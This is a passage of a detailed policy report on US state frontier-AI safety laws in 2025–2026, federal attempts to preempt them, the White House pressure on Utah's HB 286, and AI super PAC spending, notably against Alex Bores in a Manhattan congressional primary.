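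Audits under the Illinois law begin on 1 January 2028, a year after it takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same date for the large developers' framework duty. Congress therefore has about eighteen months from Pritzker's signature to override the audit requirement before any company has to meet it. Dougherty reports that New York requires one audit when a company first becomes large enough, but the amended New York text contains no such duty. Latham & Watkins found no equivalent in either state.

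Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws amount to a patchwork. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine calls the laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. The second description is more accurate for the main duties, since one framework could probably satisfy all three laws. Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so a large developer can hardly avoid them. The laws differ mostly in reporting deadlines, audits and New York's registration scheme.

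In September 2026, California returned to the question of who should check AI developers' work, with SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors. The comparison below omits both bills because neither began as a list of duties for frontier developers. Rules for certifiers and auditors could answer part of TechNet's objection, but they would not settle what counts as a safe model.

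### What survived from SB 1047

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
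| Duty to prevent harm | Reasonable care, ability to shut models down, no release at unreasonable risk | Follow the company's own framework | Follow the company's own framework | Follow the company's own framework |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency | 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency |
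| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | Never took effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits a year later |
| Industry | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic gave it qualified approval | Trade associations opposed it; Anthropic backed it | Investors and trade associations sought a veto; Tech:NYC welcomed the signed version | OpenAI and Anthropic backed it; TechNet objected to audits |

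The largest loss is SB 1047's duty to prevent harm, under which a court could have asked whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Under the three enacted laws, the state mainly asks whether the developer published what it should have, told the truth and kept its own promises. None of these laws makes a developer liable to the state for a catastrophe itself. New York's text preserves rights under other laws, so an injured person could still sue under ordinary tort law, as they could before 2025. Evidence that the company had ignored its own published framework might help such a plaintiff.

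In one respect, the new laws go further than the bill Newsom vetoed. SB 1047's main fines required harm or an imminent threat, whereas California and New York can impose small fines on a large developer for ignoring its framework even if nobody has been hurt.

For the industry, the three laws were a partial substitute for the federal standard that Congress had refused it. The San Francisco Public Press argues that lobbyists who failed to get one national rule got something almost as good, a set of closely matching state laws. That fits the first two laws well, but Illinois then added audits. This suggests that SB 53 had not set an upper limit and that states could tighten their rules one at a time, so the industry still needs Congress if it wants a fixed limit.

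### The money in state elections

The Tech Oversight Project counted more than $20 million of AI money spent on state races by August 2026, mostly from Meta and Google (Jenkins 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). The main states were Alabama, California, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Ohio, South Dakota and Texas. AI-focused committees had spent $55.5 million on federal races by then, but state legislative campaigns cost far less than congressional ones. The project had collected more than 175 advertisements for federal and state candidates, most of which did not mention AI as an issue.

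Meta also joined Google in funding California Leads, a committee with $10 million for legislative candidates. If the count is roughly complete, by mid-August the two companies' committees had spent less than half of their roughly $50 million, net of refunds to Meta.

Leading the Future worked mainly on congressional races but endorsed 18 state legislative candidates, all Republicans, in Arizona, Florida, Georgia, Michigan, Mississippi, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah. None of these states had passed a frontier law. The network wants a single federal standard, so friendly state legislators help it mostly by not passing state AI laws.

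The network also backed candidates for governor. It spent $800,000 on Ty Masterson, the president of the Kansas Senate, who won the Republican primary in August, and pledged $5 million to support Byron Donalds in Florida. Public First also ran advertisements for Donalds, because he appeared to oppose federal preemption of state AI laws. He had also signalled support for an AI bill of rights that Florida's legislature did not pass. The two networks had opposite aims, so at least one of them had probably misjudged him.

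Illinois, where Meta had paid into several legislative races, is a better test of what the money achieved. The Illinois House passed SB 315 with no votes against it, so no member Meta had supported voted against the bill. Meta may not have asked them to. Its complaints about state regulation extend well beyond frontier safety, and two of its main competitors supported the bill.

### Were sponsors deterred?

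State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 of them, or about one in nine, according to a CCIA count reported by Broadband Breakfast. CCIA lobbies against many such bills and has an interest in a high count. It published the count in November 2025, before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, so SB 53 was the only frontier safety law it could have included. The total is therefore a better measure of AI legislation in general than of the rules the super PACs were fighting over. Leading the Future also did not exist for most of 2025.

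The industry kept losing some of these fights. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

The best evidence on whether the spending deterred legislators is what individual sponsors did next. Wiener wrote SB 53 after the campaign against SB 1047. Gounardes said in January 2026 that he would return to the provisions he had lost. The Illinois sponsors carried a bill with audits after the attacks on Bores had begun. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, withdrew his frontier bill, HB 286, in early 2026, but said in December he would bring it back in the next session. Keith reports that he and his colleagues were considering whether to make audits mandatory, which would make the new law stricter than California's.

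These legislators are the least likely to show deterrence, because they had already accepted the risk of sponsoring a bill. Legislators who considered sponsoring one and decided against it leave no record, and the millions spent against Bores may have been aimed mostly at them. The sponsors who went ahead lost more in the final negotiations than they gave up in advance. In New York the decisive changes came from a governor seeking re-election, and in California they came from amendments made in the last weeks of the session, when it was hardest for the public to see who was asking for what.

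## November 2025 to mid-2026: the defence bill, the executive order and the lawsuits

After the 99 to 1 vote, supporters of preemption looked for another bill that members of Congress would find hard to oppose. They chose the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy each year and often carries unrelated measures.

### The defence bill

On 17 November 2025, the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said that Republican leaders were circulating language to ban the enforcement of state AI laws, according to StateScoop's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They had not published the text, so people outside the negotiations did not know how long the ban would last or whether it would come with a federal rule. Trump backed the plan the next day, calling for "one Federal Standard" in the defence bill or a separate bill. In the summer he had left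 it to Ted Cruz to report his support. Duball's IAPP article *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* suggested that an open endorsement might win over Republicans who had resisted the first attempt.

Prominent Republicans still objected. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, called the ban "a subsidy to Big Tech". Sarah Huckabee Sanders opposed it again, and Josh Hawley hinted that heavier industry lobbying had revived the idea.

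Among Democrats, Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called the ban "a poison pill" and promised to block it. On 26 November more than 70 House Democrats wrote to the leaders of both parties to oppose it. The signers included Ro Khanna and Ami Bera, who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 in 2024, and Nancy Pelosi, who had criticised that bill. They now praised its milder successor, SB 53, as a common-sense framework. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts also signed, eight months before she and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act.

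Republican leaders left the ban out of the final bill in December, most likely because the defence bill, unlike the reconciliation bill, needed 60 votes in the Senate. Losing Democratic votes over the ban would have put the whole defence bill at risk. Hawley and several Republican governors also opposed the ban, so the leaders could not count on all 53 Republican senators either.

### The executive order

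Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A draft had leaked on 19 November, while Republicans were still negotiating over the defence bill, so the White House had prepared an alternative before the attempt to use the bill failed. Duball reported that the draft criticised both Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 53. The signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), names only Colorado's.

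The order required the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, from which a new Justice Department task force could choose laws to challenge in court. States with laws on the list would also lose money from BEAD, the broadband programme that Cruz had used for the moratorium. This time only "non-deployment funds" were at stake, the money left over once a state has paid to extend its networks. Other agencies had to consider whether they could refuse discretionary grants to states with such laws unless those states agreed not to enforce them while receiving the money.

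Trump also directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. He told the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law already overrides state laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs".

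| Lever | Deadline | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | 10 January 2026 | Joined one company's suit, against Colorado; no ruling |
| Commerce Department list of onerous laws | 11 March | Apparently none |
| Notice on broadband funds | 11 March | Apparently none |
| FCC proceeding on disclosure | 90 days after the Commerce list | Apparently none |
| FTC policy statement | 11 March | Proposed on 1 July, not final |

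The three entries marked "apparently none" are inferred from a lack of coverage. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), which reviews the year's attempts at preemption, covers the order, the lawsuits and the FTC's proposal but does not mention a Commerce list or an FCC proceeding. If Commerce has not published a list, the FCC's deadline has not started to run, and no state can have lost broadband money for being on the list.

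The order ends with a recommendation for Congress, which the White House published as a legislative framework in March 2026. Trump specified that this recommendation must not propose overriding state laws on child safety, data centres or states' own use of AI. Those exceptions do not limit the task force or the conditions on grants, which mattered in Utah two months later.

### What an order can do to a state law

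An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so every measure in Trump's order depends on powers that the Constitution or an earlier act of Congress already provides. The order requires officials to carry it out "consistent with applicable law".

The administration relies partly on the Commerce Clause. Courts can strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law, and the order claims that some states "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". This is difficult to prove. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California pork law, although most of the farmers who had to change their practices to sell there were in other states. SB 53 also affects companies outside California, but it treats them the same as Californian developers.

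The task force may also argue that existing federal regulations override state laws. But hardly any federal regulations cover frontier models, and the administration has worked to remove federal requirements on AI. Danielle Davis of the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, a think tank, told Duball that the Justice Department "would not be enforcing a clear federal standard Congress passed" but using lawsuits to create one.

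The broadband condition raises a different problem, because courts generally expect conditions on federal grants to serve the grant's purpose and to have a basis in a law that Congress passed. This is probably why Trump told Commerce to describe how conflicting AI laws threaten the building of networks. The connection is weak, since a rule about publishing safety plans does not prevent companies from building them.

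Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote days after the signing that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right, but the administration did not need that authority to sue. As Davis acknowledged, the Justice Department has often sued states. If a state AI law violates the Constitution, a court can strike it down whatever the president's motives for suing.

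### Colorado

The first case began on 9 April 2026, when Elon Musk's xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act, which would have taken effect on 30 June. The act, passed in 2024, required disclosure and risk reduction from developers of "high-risk" systems, those that influence decisions in education, employment, finance, healthcare and housing. xAI argued that the First Amendment protects AI models as a form of expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026).

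The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April and asked the federal court in Denver to declare the act invalid and forbid its enforcement. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, described this as the first time the federal government had directly joined litigation against a state AI law.

The Justice Department based its case on the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which restricts discrimination by governments. Colorado's act required companies to guard against unintended disparate impact, where a system produces worse results for one race or sex. The department argued that companies could do this only by treating people differently by race or sex, and that the act also excused some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The argument could apply far beyond AI, because federal employment law has for decades restricted practices with a disparate impact.

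No court decided whether it was correct. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the original act that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that the rewrite came before any ruling on either suit. Because the original act is gone, the court may never need to decide the question.

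The retreat from the original law began before the lawsuits. Polis had signed it in 2024 with stated reservations, and legislators had already postponed it from February to June 2026. They faced the June deadline with or without a lawsuit. The rewrite came five weeks after xAI sued, and the suits probably strengthened those who wanted a weaker law.

### The FTC's proposed statement

On 1 July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on its policy statement, almost four months after the order's deadline. The FTC argues that people who use AI systems expect accurate answers, and that a company may be deceiving them if it deliberately steers its model away from what they expect without telling them. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids such deception. On this view, a state law that requires such steering pushes the company into breaking federal law, which overrides conflicting state law. The FTC (2026)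 gave Colorado's AI Act as its example, although Colorado had replaced the act seven weeks earlier.

The law firm Steptoe notes that the FTC presented the statement as guidance, not a rule. Guidance can indicate to companies which cases the agency might bring, but it does not bind a court deciding whether federal law overrides a state's. The digital rights group EFF (2026) told the FTC that it had exceeded its authority and could not preempt state AI laws "that Congress has not displaced". EPIC (2026) made the same objection on the last day for comments and added that the agency had not shown how a company deceives anyone by obeying a state law.

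The theory has another weakness. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the FTC plans to pursue companies that distort outputs towards *undisclosed* objectives. If the deception is hiding the objective, a company could comply with both Colorado and the FTC by disclosing it to users. The two laws would then conflict much less than the FTC suggests, and perhaps not at all.

EFF also objected on free speech grounds, saying the statement would make the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that disclaimers would make this worse. xAI had made a First Amendment argument against Colorado three months earlier. If a court accepted both arguments, the states and the FTC would have little room to regulate what AI models produce.

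### Frontier safety laws in court

Nobody appears to have challenged a frontier safety law in court by late November 2026. By then, SB 53 had been in force for almost eleven months, and the New York and Illinois laws were due to take effect in January 2027.

The legal theories tried so far fit AI safety laws badly. SB 53 does not require a model to give different answers, so the FTC's argument about accuracy does not apply to it, and it has nothing to do with race or sex. It might be challenged on two other grounds. First, the order told Commerce to look for laws that force developers to disclose information "in a manner that would violate the First Amendment", which could describe a duty to publish safety plans. Second, a court that treated models as protected expression, as xAI wants, might be more sceptical of any law about their design.

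SB 53 also remains unchallenged partly because of who would have to sue. Anthropic supported the law and OpenAI has proposed it as a model for federal law, so neither has much reason to. Another large developer could sue, and so could the Justice Department, which does not need a willing company. The administration dislikes the law, and David Sacks, the venture capitalist who served as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, criticised it as part of a patchwork of state laws. Still, the department instead challenged Colorado's anti-discrimination act, which was not yet in force and which the state's own politicians doubted.

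The order did not stop other states from passing frontier laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump signed the order, and Pritzker signed the Illinois law the following July. Both governors are Democrats and had little reason to help the White House.

### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican and former Google salesman, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. The bill had the same thresholds as SB 53 and similar duties, including a 15-day deadline for incident reports. It went further by requiring child protection plans for chatbots that minors might foreseeably use and that had at least a million monthly users. Fines could reach $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for later ones, according to a summary by the Better Utah Institute, an advocacy group.

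Fiefia often cited Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself. Raine's family alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that ChatGPT encouraged him. A House committee approved the bill 8–0 on 27 January.

On 5 February, the House majority leader, Casey Snider, had the bill "circled", meaning postponed but kept on the calendar. On 12 February, the White House sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), to the Republican leader of the state Senate, Kirk Cullimore. It calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, and gives no legal reason. Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026) reports, citing a source, that officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill and that one had said no change he could make would satisfy them.

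UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) places the memo a few days before the House set the bill aside, but the bill tracker PRIA shows that the House did so a week before the memo. The memo therefore cannot have caused the postponement, though the private conversations might have, since they began at about the same time. The memo probably ensured that the bill stayed set aside.

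The House sent the bill back to the Rules Committee on 3 March and, three days later, filed it with the bills that had not passed. The legislative records show no Senate action on it, though some later accounts, including Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), say it died in the state Senate. The confusion may have arisen because the White House had written to a senator.

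Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, responded that "regulation should be left to the states" and that he would act against companies selling sexualised chatbots to children. Mike Schultz, the Speaker of the Utah House, said that he understood the administration's concerns and that legislators would keep studying the bill. Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, said that the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when KUER asked (*Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*, 2026). Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, doubted that reason, pointing out that Sacks had pushed to loosen limits on selling advanced chips to China.

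In a joint letter, Republican legislators objected to officials "seeking to pressure lawmakers in Utah and other states", as quoted by the law firm Mintz (2026). Brad Carson of Public First, who also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, accused Sacks of trying to "steamroll any law that gets in tech's way" (ARI). The administration's resistance also stalled AI bills in Republican-controlled Louisiana and Missouri, according to AP's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026). In Florida, a DeSantis-backed bill on children's use of AI passed the Senate but failed in the House.

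One memo and some phone calls did more to stop a frontier AI bill than the order's legal measures had by then. They worked because the officials and the legislators belonged to the same party. The method takes little effort, but it does not help much in states where Democrats hold power, which are the states that have passed frontier AI laws.

### Fiefia's primary

Before the 2026 session began, Fiefia had announced he would run for the state Senate against Dan McCay, a fellow Republican who had held the seat since 2019. McCay thought the White House was right to oppose HB 286. He told AP that the bill covered much more than child safety and "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business".

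That prediction was doubtful. The largest developers already had to meet similar duties under California's law, and leaving Utah would not have exempted them from HB 286 if they still did business there. McCay was right that the bill went well beyond children, although Fiefia usually presented it as a child safety measure.

Fiefia made AI regulation the centre of his campaign and beat McCay, the sitting senator, by 69.5 to 30.5 percent in the 23 June primary. The result may not be a verdict on the White House's intervention, though supporters of AI safety laws have an obvious reason to present it as one. In KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026), Damon Cann, a political scientist at Utah State University, said that Fiefia was popular in his House district, which overlapped with the Senate seat, that some voters resented McCay's part in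 redesigning the state flag, and that others simply wanted a change. Cann did not mention HB 286.

He did name a technology issue in another race that night. Stuart Adams, the president of the Senate, lost his primary largely because of anger over a planned data centre. Many voters who dislike data centres may also want safety rules for AI models, but a vote against one building project is weak evidence of support for published safety frameworks.

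By early June, the national AI networks Leading the Future and Public First had also put a combined $1.3 million into Utah's congressional primaries, according to Deseret News' *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard* (2026).

The result supports a narrower conclusion, that a Republican legislator could defy the Trump administration on AI, campaign on it, and still win easily among Republican voters. That may matter to legislators in other states who are deciding whether to sponsor a similar bill. In November, Fiefia won the general election with about 55% of the vote in the preliminary count. In January he takes McCay's place in the Utah Senate, where he can reintroduce his bill, which did not reach the Senate the first time.

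## March to September 2026: the congressional primaries and the campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores lost a Manhattan primary for Congress to Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026, the same night Doug Fiefia won his state Senate primary in Utah. Bores and Lasher had both co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future had spent more than $8 million against Bores, and committees that favour stricter AI rules spent more than twice as much to support him. Leading the Future had not spent against any other candidate, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

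### The race for Nadler's seat

Jerry Nadler, who had served in the House since 1992, announced in September 2025 that he would retire. His district, New York's 12th, covers Manhattan from 14th Street to the top of Central Park. He had won it with about 81% of the vote in 2024, so the Democratic primary was almost certain to decide his successor.

Bores, a 35-year-old computer engineer who represented part of the Upper East Side in the state Assembly, entered the race in October. Lasher represented the Upper West Side and had worked for Nadler, the former mayor Michael Bloomberg and Governor Hochul. The most famous candidate was Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson. George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican, ran on a promise to impeach Trump.

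Leading the Future began campaigning against Bores in November 2025, when traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave Lasher a 61% chance of winning and Bores 10%. Bores treated the attack as free publicity and told WIRED that he wanted to thank the super PAC for "their partnership" in drawing attention to AI regulation. He led the field in fundraising at the start of 2026, City & State (2026) reported, but a larger share of Lasher's donations came from the district, and Lasher's campaign manager joked about Bores's support in Berkeley.

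### The advertisements against him

In December, Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, spent nearly $120,000 on its first advertisement. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report, quotes an early advertisement, probably the same one, that stated the network's real complaint about Bores, warning of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation".

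In January, Think Big spent $326,000 on an advertisement about Bores's past work at Palantir, a data company with a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency. Think Big claimed he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE", according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). The magazine had already established that his years at Palantir overlapped with the contract. Bores said he never worked on it, had kept immigration work out of a Justice Department contract he did work on, and had left because of the company's dealings with ICE. The magazine noted that the controversy began well before he left, which weakens his stated reason for leaving, but the overlap in dates does not show that he built anything for ICE.

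Bores's campaign sent cease-and-desist letters to Think Big and to television stations. Josh Vlasto, who helps run the network, responded by demanding that Bores disclose everything he did at Palantir and what it paid him. The criticism over Palantir was awkward for the network because one of its donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded the company. Vlasto pointed out that Lonsdale had given to the network's Republican arm, not to Think Big.

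Immigration was a much better subject for an attack in this district than the patchwork of state AI laws. Federal agents had recently killed two people in Minneapolis, and Lasher went there that month to join the protests. Most of the Democratic candidates wanted to abolish ICE. Probably few of their voters had a view on whether states or Congress should regulate frontier models.

Later advertisements tried to turn Bores's own supporters against him. In 2022, a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud, had spent $100,000 to help elect him to the Assembly. Think Big asked in one advertisement, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" (quoted in Wieder 2026, *'I got crushed'*). The question presupposes that somebody should regulate AI. By then the network had stopped asking voters to oppose Bores's policy and was asking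 them only to distrust him.

Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five commercials in one break during a televised debate on 4 June were about Bores. One, from Think Big, claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. In another, a robotic voice introduced itself as an AI super PAC that Trump's donors had built to destroy Bores. The third presented him as a champion of the working class. Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic arm of the Public First network, campaigned on the RAISE Act, telling voters that Bores had seen "how dangerous unregulated AI could be".

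### How much each side spent

Most sources put the spending against Bores at slightly over $8 million, though he said in his statement on election night that it was over $10 million. Estimates of the money on his side vary more. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) gives Politico's figure of about $18 million. Transformer counted over $19 million:

- more than $13 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC,
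- $3.3 million from You Can Push Back, a committee funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen,
- $2.5 million from Dream NYC, whose largest donors included an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee who both work on AI safety.

WYSU reports only combined spending for and against Bores. Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic spent more than $23 million, and all AI and technology groups spent more than $29 million. Subtracting the $8 million spent against Bores leaves about $15 million and $21 million spent supporting him. The difference is close to what Larsen's committee and Dream NYC spent together, so the two estimates differ mainly in whether they count those groups. Employees of AI companies also gave more than $450,000 directly to his campaign.

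Most of this money came late. Around the start of June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed $4.2 million spent against Bores and $5.5 million for him. This suggests that about half the money against him and some 70% of the money for him came in roughly the last three weeks. In total, the AI committees spent about $250 per vote cast in the primary.

Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind Lasher, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Together, the two sums put the outside money that helped Lasher at about $18 million, roughly the same as the outside money that helped Bores.

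### Polls and result

Lasher won by 41,940 votes to 37,637. The table sets the result beside five polls, with all figures in percent.

| Date | Poll | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February to 2 March | For Conway's campaign | 11 | 11 | 25 | 16 | 33 |
| 26–27 February | For Public First Action | 20 | 19 | 18 | 13 | 30 |
| 9–13 March | Hart Research Associates | 19 | 14 | 22 | 10 | 28 |
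| 16–22 April | Independent, according to Transformer | 19 | 28 | 20 | 9 | 23 |
| 16–17 May | Emerson College Polling | 20 | 22 | 11 | 10 | 32 |
| 23 June | Result | 35 | 39 | 11 | 6 | – |

City & State (2026) reported the Conway poll, and Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported the one for Public First Action. The polls overlap in time but differ by nine points on Bores. Both sponsors had a stake in the result, and small differences in how pollsters choose likely voters can greatly change the results in a low-turnout primary. Changes from one row to the next are therefore poor evidence of any advertisement's effect.

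The Emerson College Polling (2026) poll, sponsored by a local television station, is a better starting point for the last five weeks. Between that poll and the vote, Lasher gained 17 points and Bores gained 15. The gap between them grew slightly even though groups supporting Bores spent about three times as much over that period as Think Big spent against him, which suggests that advertising was not decisive at that stage. However, the poll's margin of error was nearly five points, so it could hide a modest effect in either direction.

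### Why Bores lost

The simplest explanation for Bores's loss is Leading the Future's spending. He lost by 4,303 votes, so he would have won if about 2,150 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead. Attack ads worth $8 million could plausibly have swayed that many.

Hart Research Associates' *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026), the March poll in the table, provides some direct evidence that the attacks hurt Bores. By around that time, Think Big had spent nearly $2 million. Hart asked 404 likely voters whether they had recently heard anything about Bores, and 41% said they had. For 20% it was mostly negative and for 14% mostly positive. Bores and Lasher had equal shares of positive opinion, but 17% of voters had a negative opinion of Bores, compared with 6% for Lasher.

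The same poll supports the opposite explanation, that the attacks made Bores better known and so helped him. More voters had an opinion of him than of Lasher (54% to 43%), and he led Lasher 38% to 24% among voters who knew all four main candidates. But those voters probably followed politics most closely, and they might have preferred a legislator with a record on AI even without the attacks. Hart asked about recent publicity only for Bores, which suggests its client had an interest in him.

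Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, made the strongest claim for this explanation. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash took him to "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat" (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). An early February poll did put Bores at 9%, although Think Big had already run two advertisements by then. But the same poll put Lasher, whom no AI committee had attacked, at 8%. Both men rose as voters got to know the field and Schlossberg and Conway fell back, but Lasher rose further, so Bores's rise alone is weak evidence of a backlash.

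The backlash is easier to see in the donations. Transformer credits Leading the Future's attack with increasing the pro-safety committees' spending for Bores. The attack also brought the local primary national news coverage, much of it favourable to him. But the committees' support let his opponents portray him as the candidate of Anthropic and a cryptocurrency billionaire, which made it harder for him to run against AI money.

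Lasher's advantages had little to do with AI. Nadler endorsed him on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026), and so did Hochul. He inherited Nadler's base on the Upper West Side. That base had carried Nadler to victory over Carolyn Maloney, the East Side's congresswoman, when a new map put them in the same district in 2022. Maloney backed Bores, but Lasher did unexpectedly well on Bores's Upper East Side. Bores was strongest in younger neighbourhoods, and older voters turn out more reliably in primaries. A Siena poll for AARP, which represents older Americans, found Lasher ahead by 32% to 21% among likely voters aged 50 and over.

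Other candidates took about a quarter of the vote, roughly six times the winning margin. New York does not use ranked ballots in congressional primaries, so nobody knows which of the two leaders those voters would have preferred.

Lasher was the favourite before the AI money arrived and still was on the day before the vote, when Kalshi's odds were 68% for him and 31% for Bores. Most likely, his base, his endorsements and Bloomberg's money won him the seat, and the attacks cost Bores some votes while also bringing him money and attention. We can't tell from one race whether Bores would have done better without Leading the Future, because the attacks and the response came together and no similar candidate ran in a similar district without them.

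### Lasher's response and the signal to other legislators

In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs or the environment.

City & State listed OpenAI among the night's winners, which is hard to reconcile with Lasher's support for a national moratorium on building data centres and limits on the government's use of AI for mass surveillance. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, overstates the similarity in writing that Lasher promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Bores had campaigned for independent safety testing of frontier models, contingency plans that might include a kill switch, and a tax on AI to compensate displaced workers. Lasher will probably vote for many of the bills Bores would have supported, but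 Bores would have made frontier safety his main subject in Congress.

Leading the Future did not claim credit for Bores's defeat. In a statement, Vlasto supported a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails" and did not mention Bores. Calvin took this as an admission that the network had not caused the defeat. But the network's leaders also had good reason not to gloat, since they would soon want Lasher's vote.

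The network had reasons to attack Bores even if Lasher was likely to win anyway. Molly White, a researcher who tracks the industry's political money, told NPR that one junior member would have little influence on federal AI rules, and that the committees mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress thought Leading the Future's message was that a politician who pushes AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target. Public First wanted to show that such a politician could count on its support.

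The second promise is harder to keep, because Public First could not defend many more sponsors as heavily as it defended Bores. It had spent $20 million by the end of June, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), and about two-thirds of that had gone to him. Leading the Future had spent about a third of its $24 million opposing him and had more in reserve. A state legislator considering an AI bill could therefore reasonably fear an attack and doubt that anyone would spend as much to defend them. But Bores came close to winning, and in eight months he went from a minor candidate to a nationally known one.

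### Wiener and Rutinel

Two other state legislators who wrote AI laws also ran for Congress that year. Scott Wiener sought the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up. Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's AI Act in the state House, sought the Democratic nomination in Colorado's 8th District. Leading the Future does not appear to have spent against either. The day after Bores lost, Transformer described him as the group's only target, and CNBC's review of spending through the end of June, by which time both states had voted, mentions no other.

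CNBC reported that the network opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a more aggressive RAISE Act than the one Hochul signed. Wiener was an equally obvious target by that standard, since SB 1047 went at least as far as Bores's original bill. The network most likely chose Bores because it expected him to lose. He was a less established politician than Wiener and already had a stronger opponent in the race. Wiener had represented San Francisco in the state Senate for almost a decade, and a failed attack on him would have shown other legislators that the industry could be beaten. Rutinel was a less natural target because the Colorado act was not a frontier safety law.

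The network did not target either man, so their results are not evidence of how an industry campaign affects a sponsor. Their cases do establish that writing a state AI law did not automatically attract such a campaign.

### Texas, North Carolina, Illinois and Montana

Elsewhere, Leading the Future mostly supported candidates, many of them running for open seats in districts their party was sure to hold. In Texas, its Republican arm, American Mission, accounted for more than three-quarters of the AI committees' spending on congressional races up to mid-March, according to The Texas Tribune. By late February, American Mission had spent about $747,000 supporting Chris Gober, a lawyer who had worked for Elon Musk's super PAC, and it paid for nearly half of all the advertising on his behalf. It also spent about $511,000 supporting Jessica Steinmann and almost $130,000 supporting Jace Yarbrough.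 All three won their nominations.

The network could be cautious in choosing candidates, as it was with Tom Sell, a fourth Texan. American Mission stayed out of the first round, in which he won 40% of the vote, more than double any rival's share. It then spent $579,000 on him in the opening weeks of the runoff.

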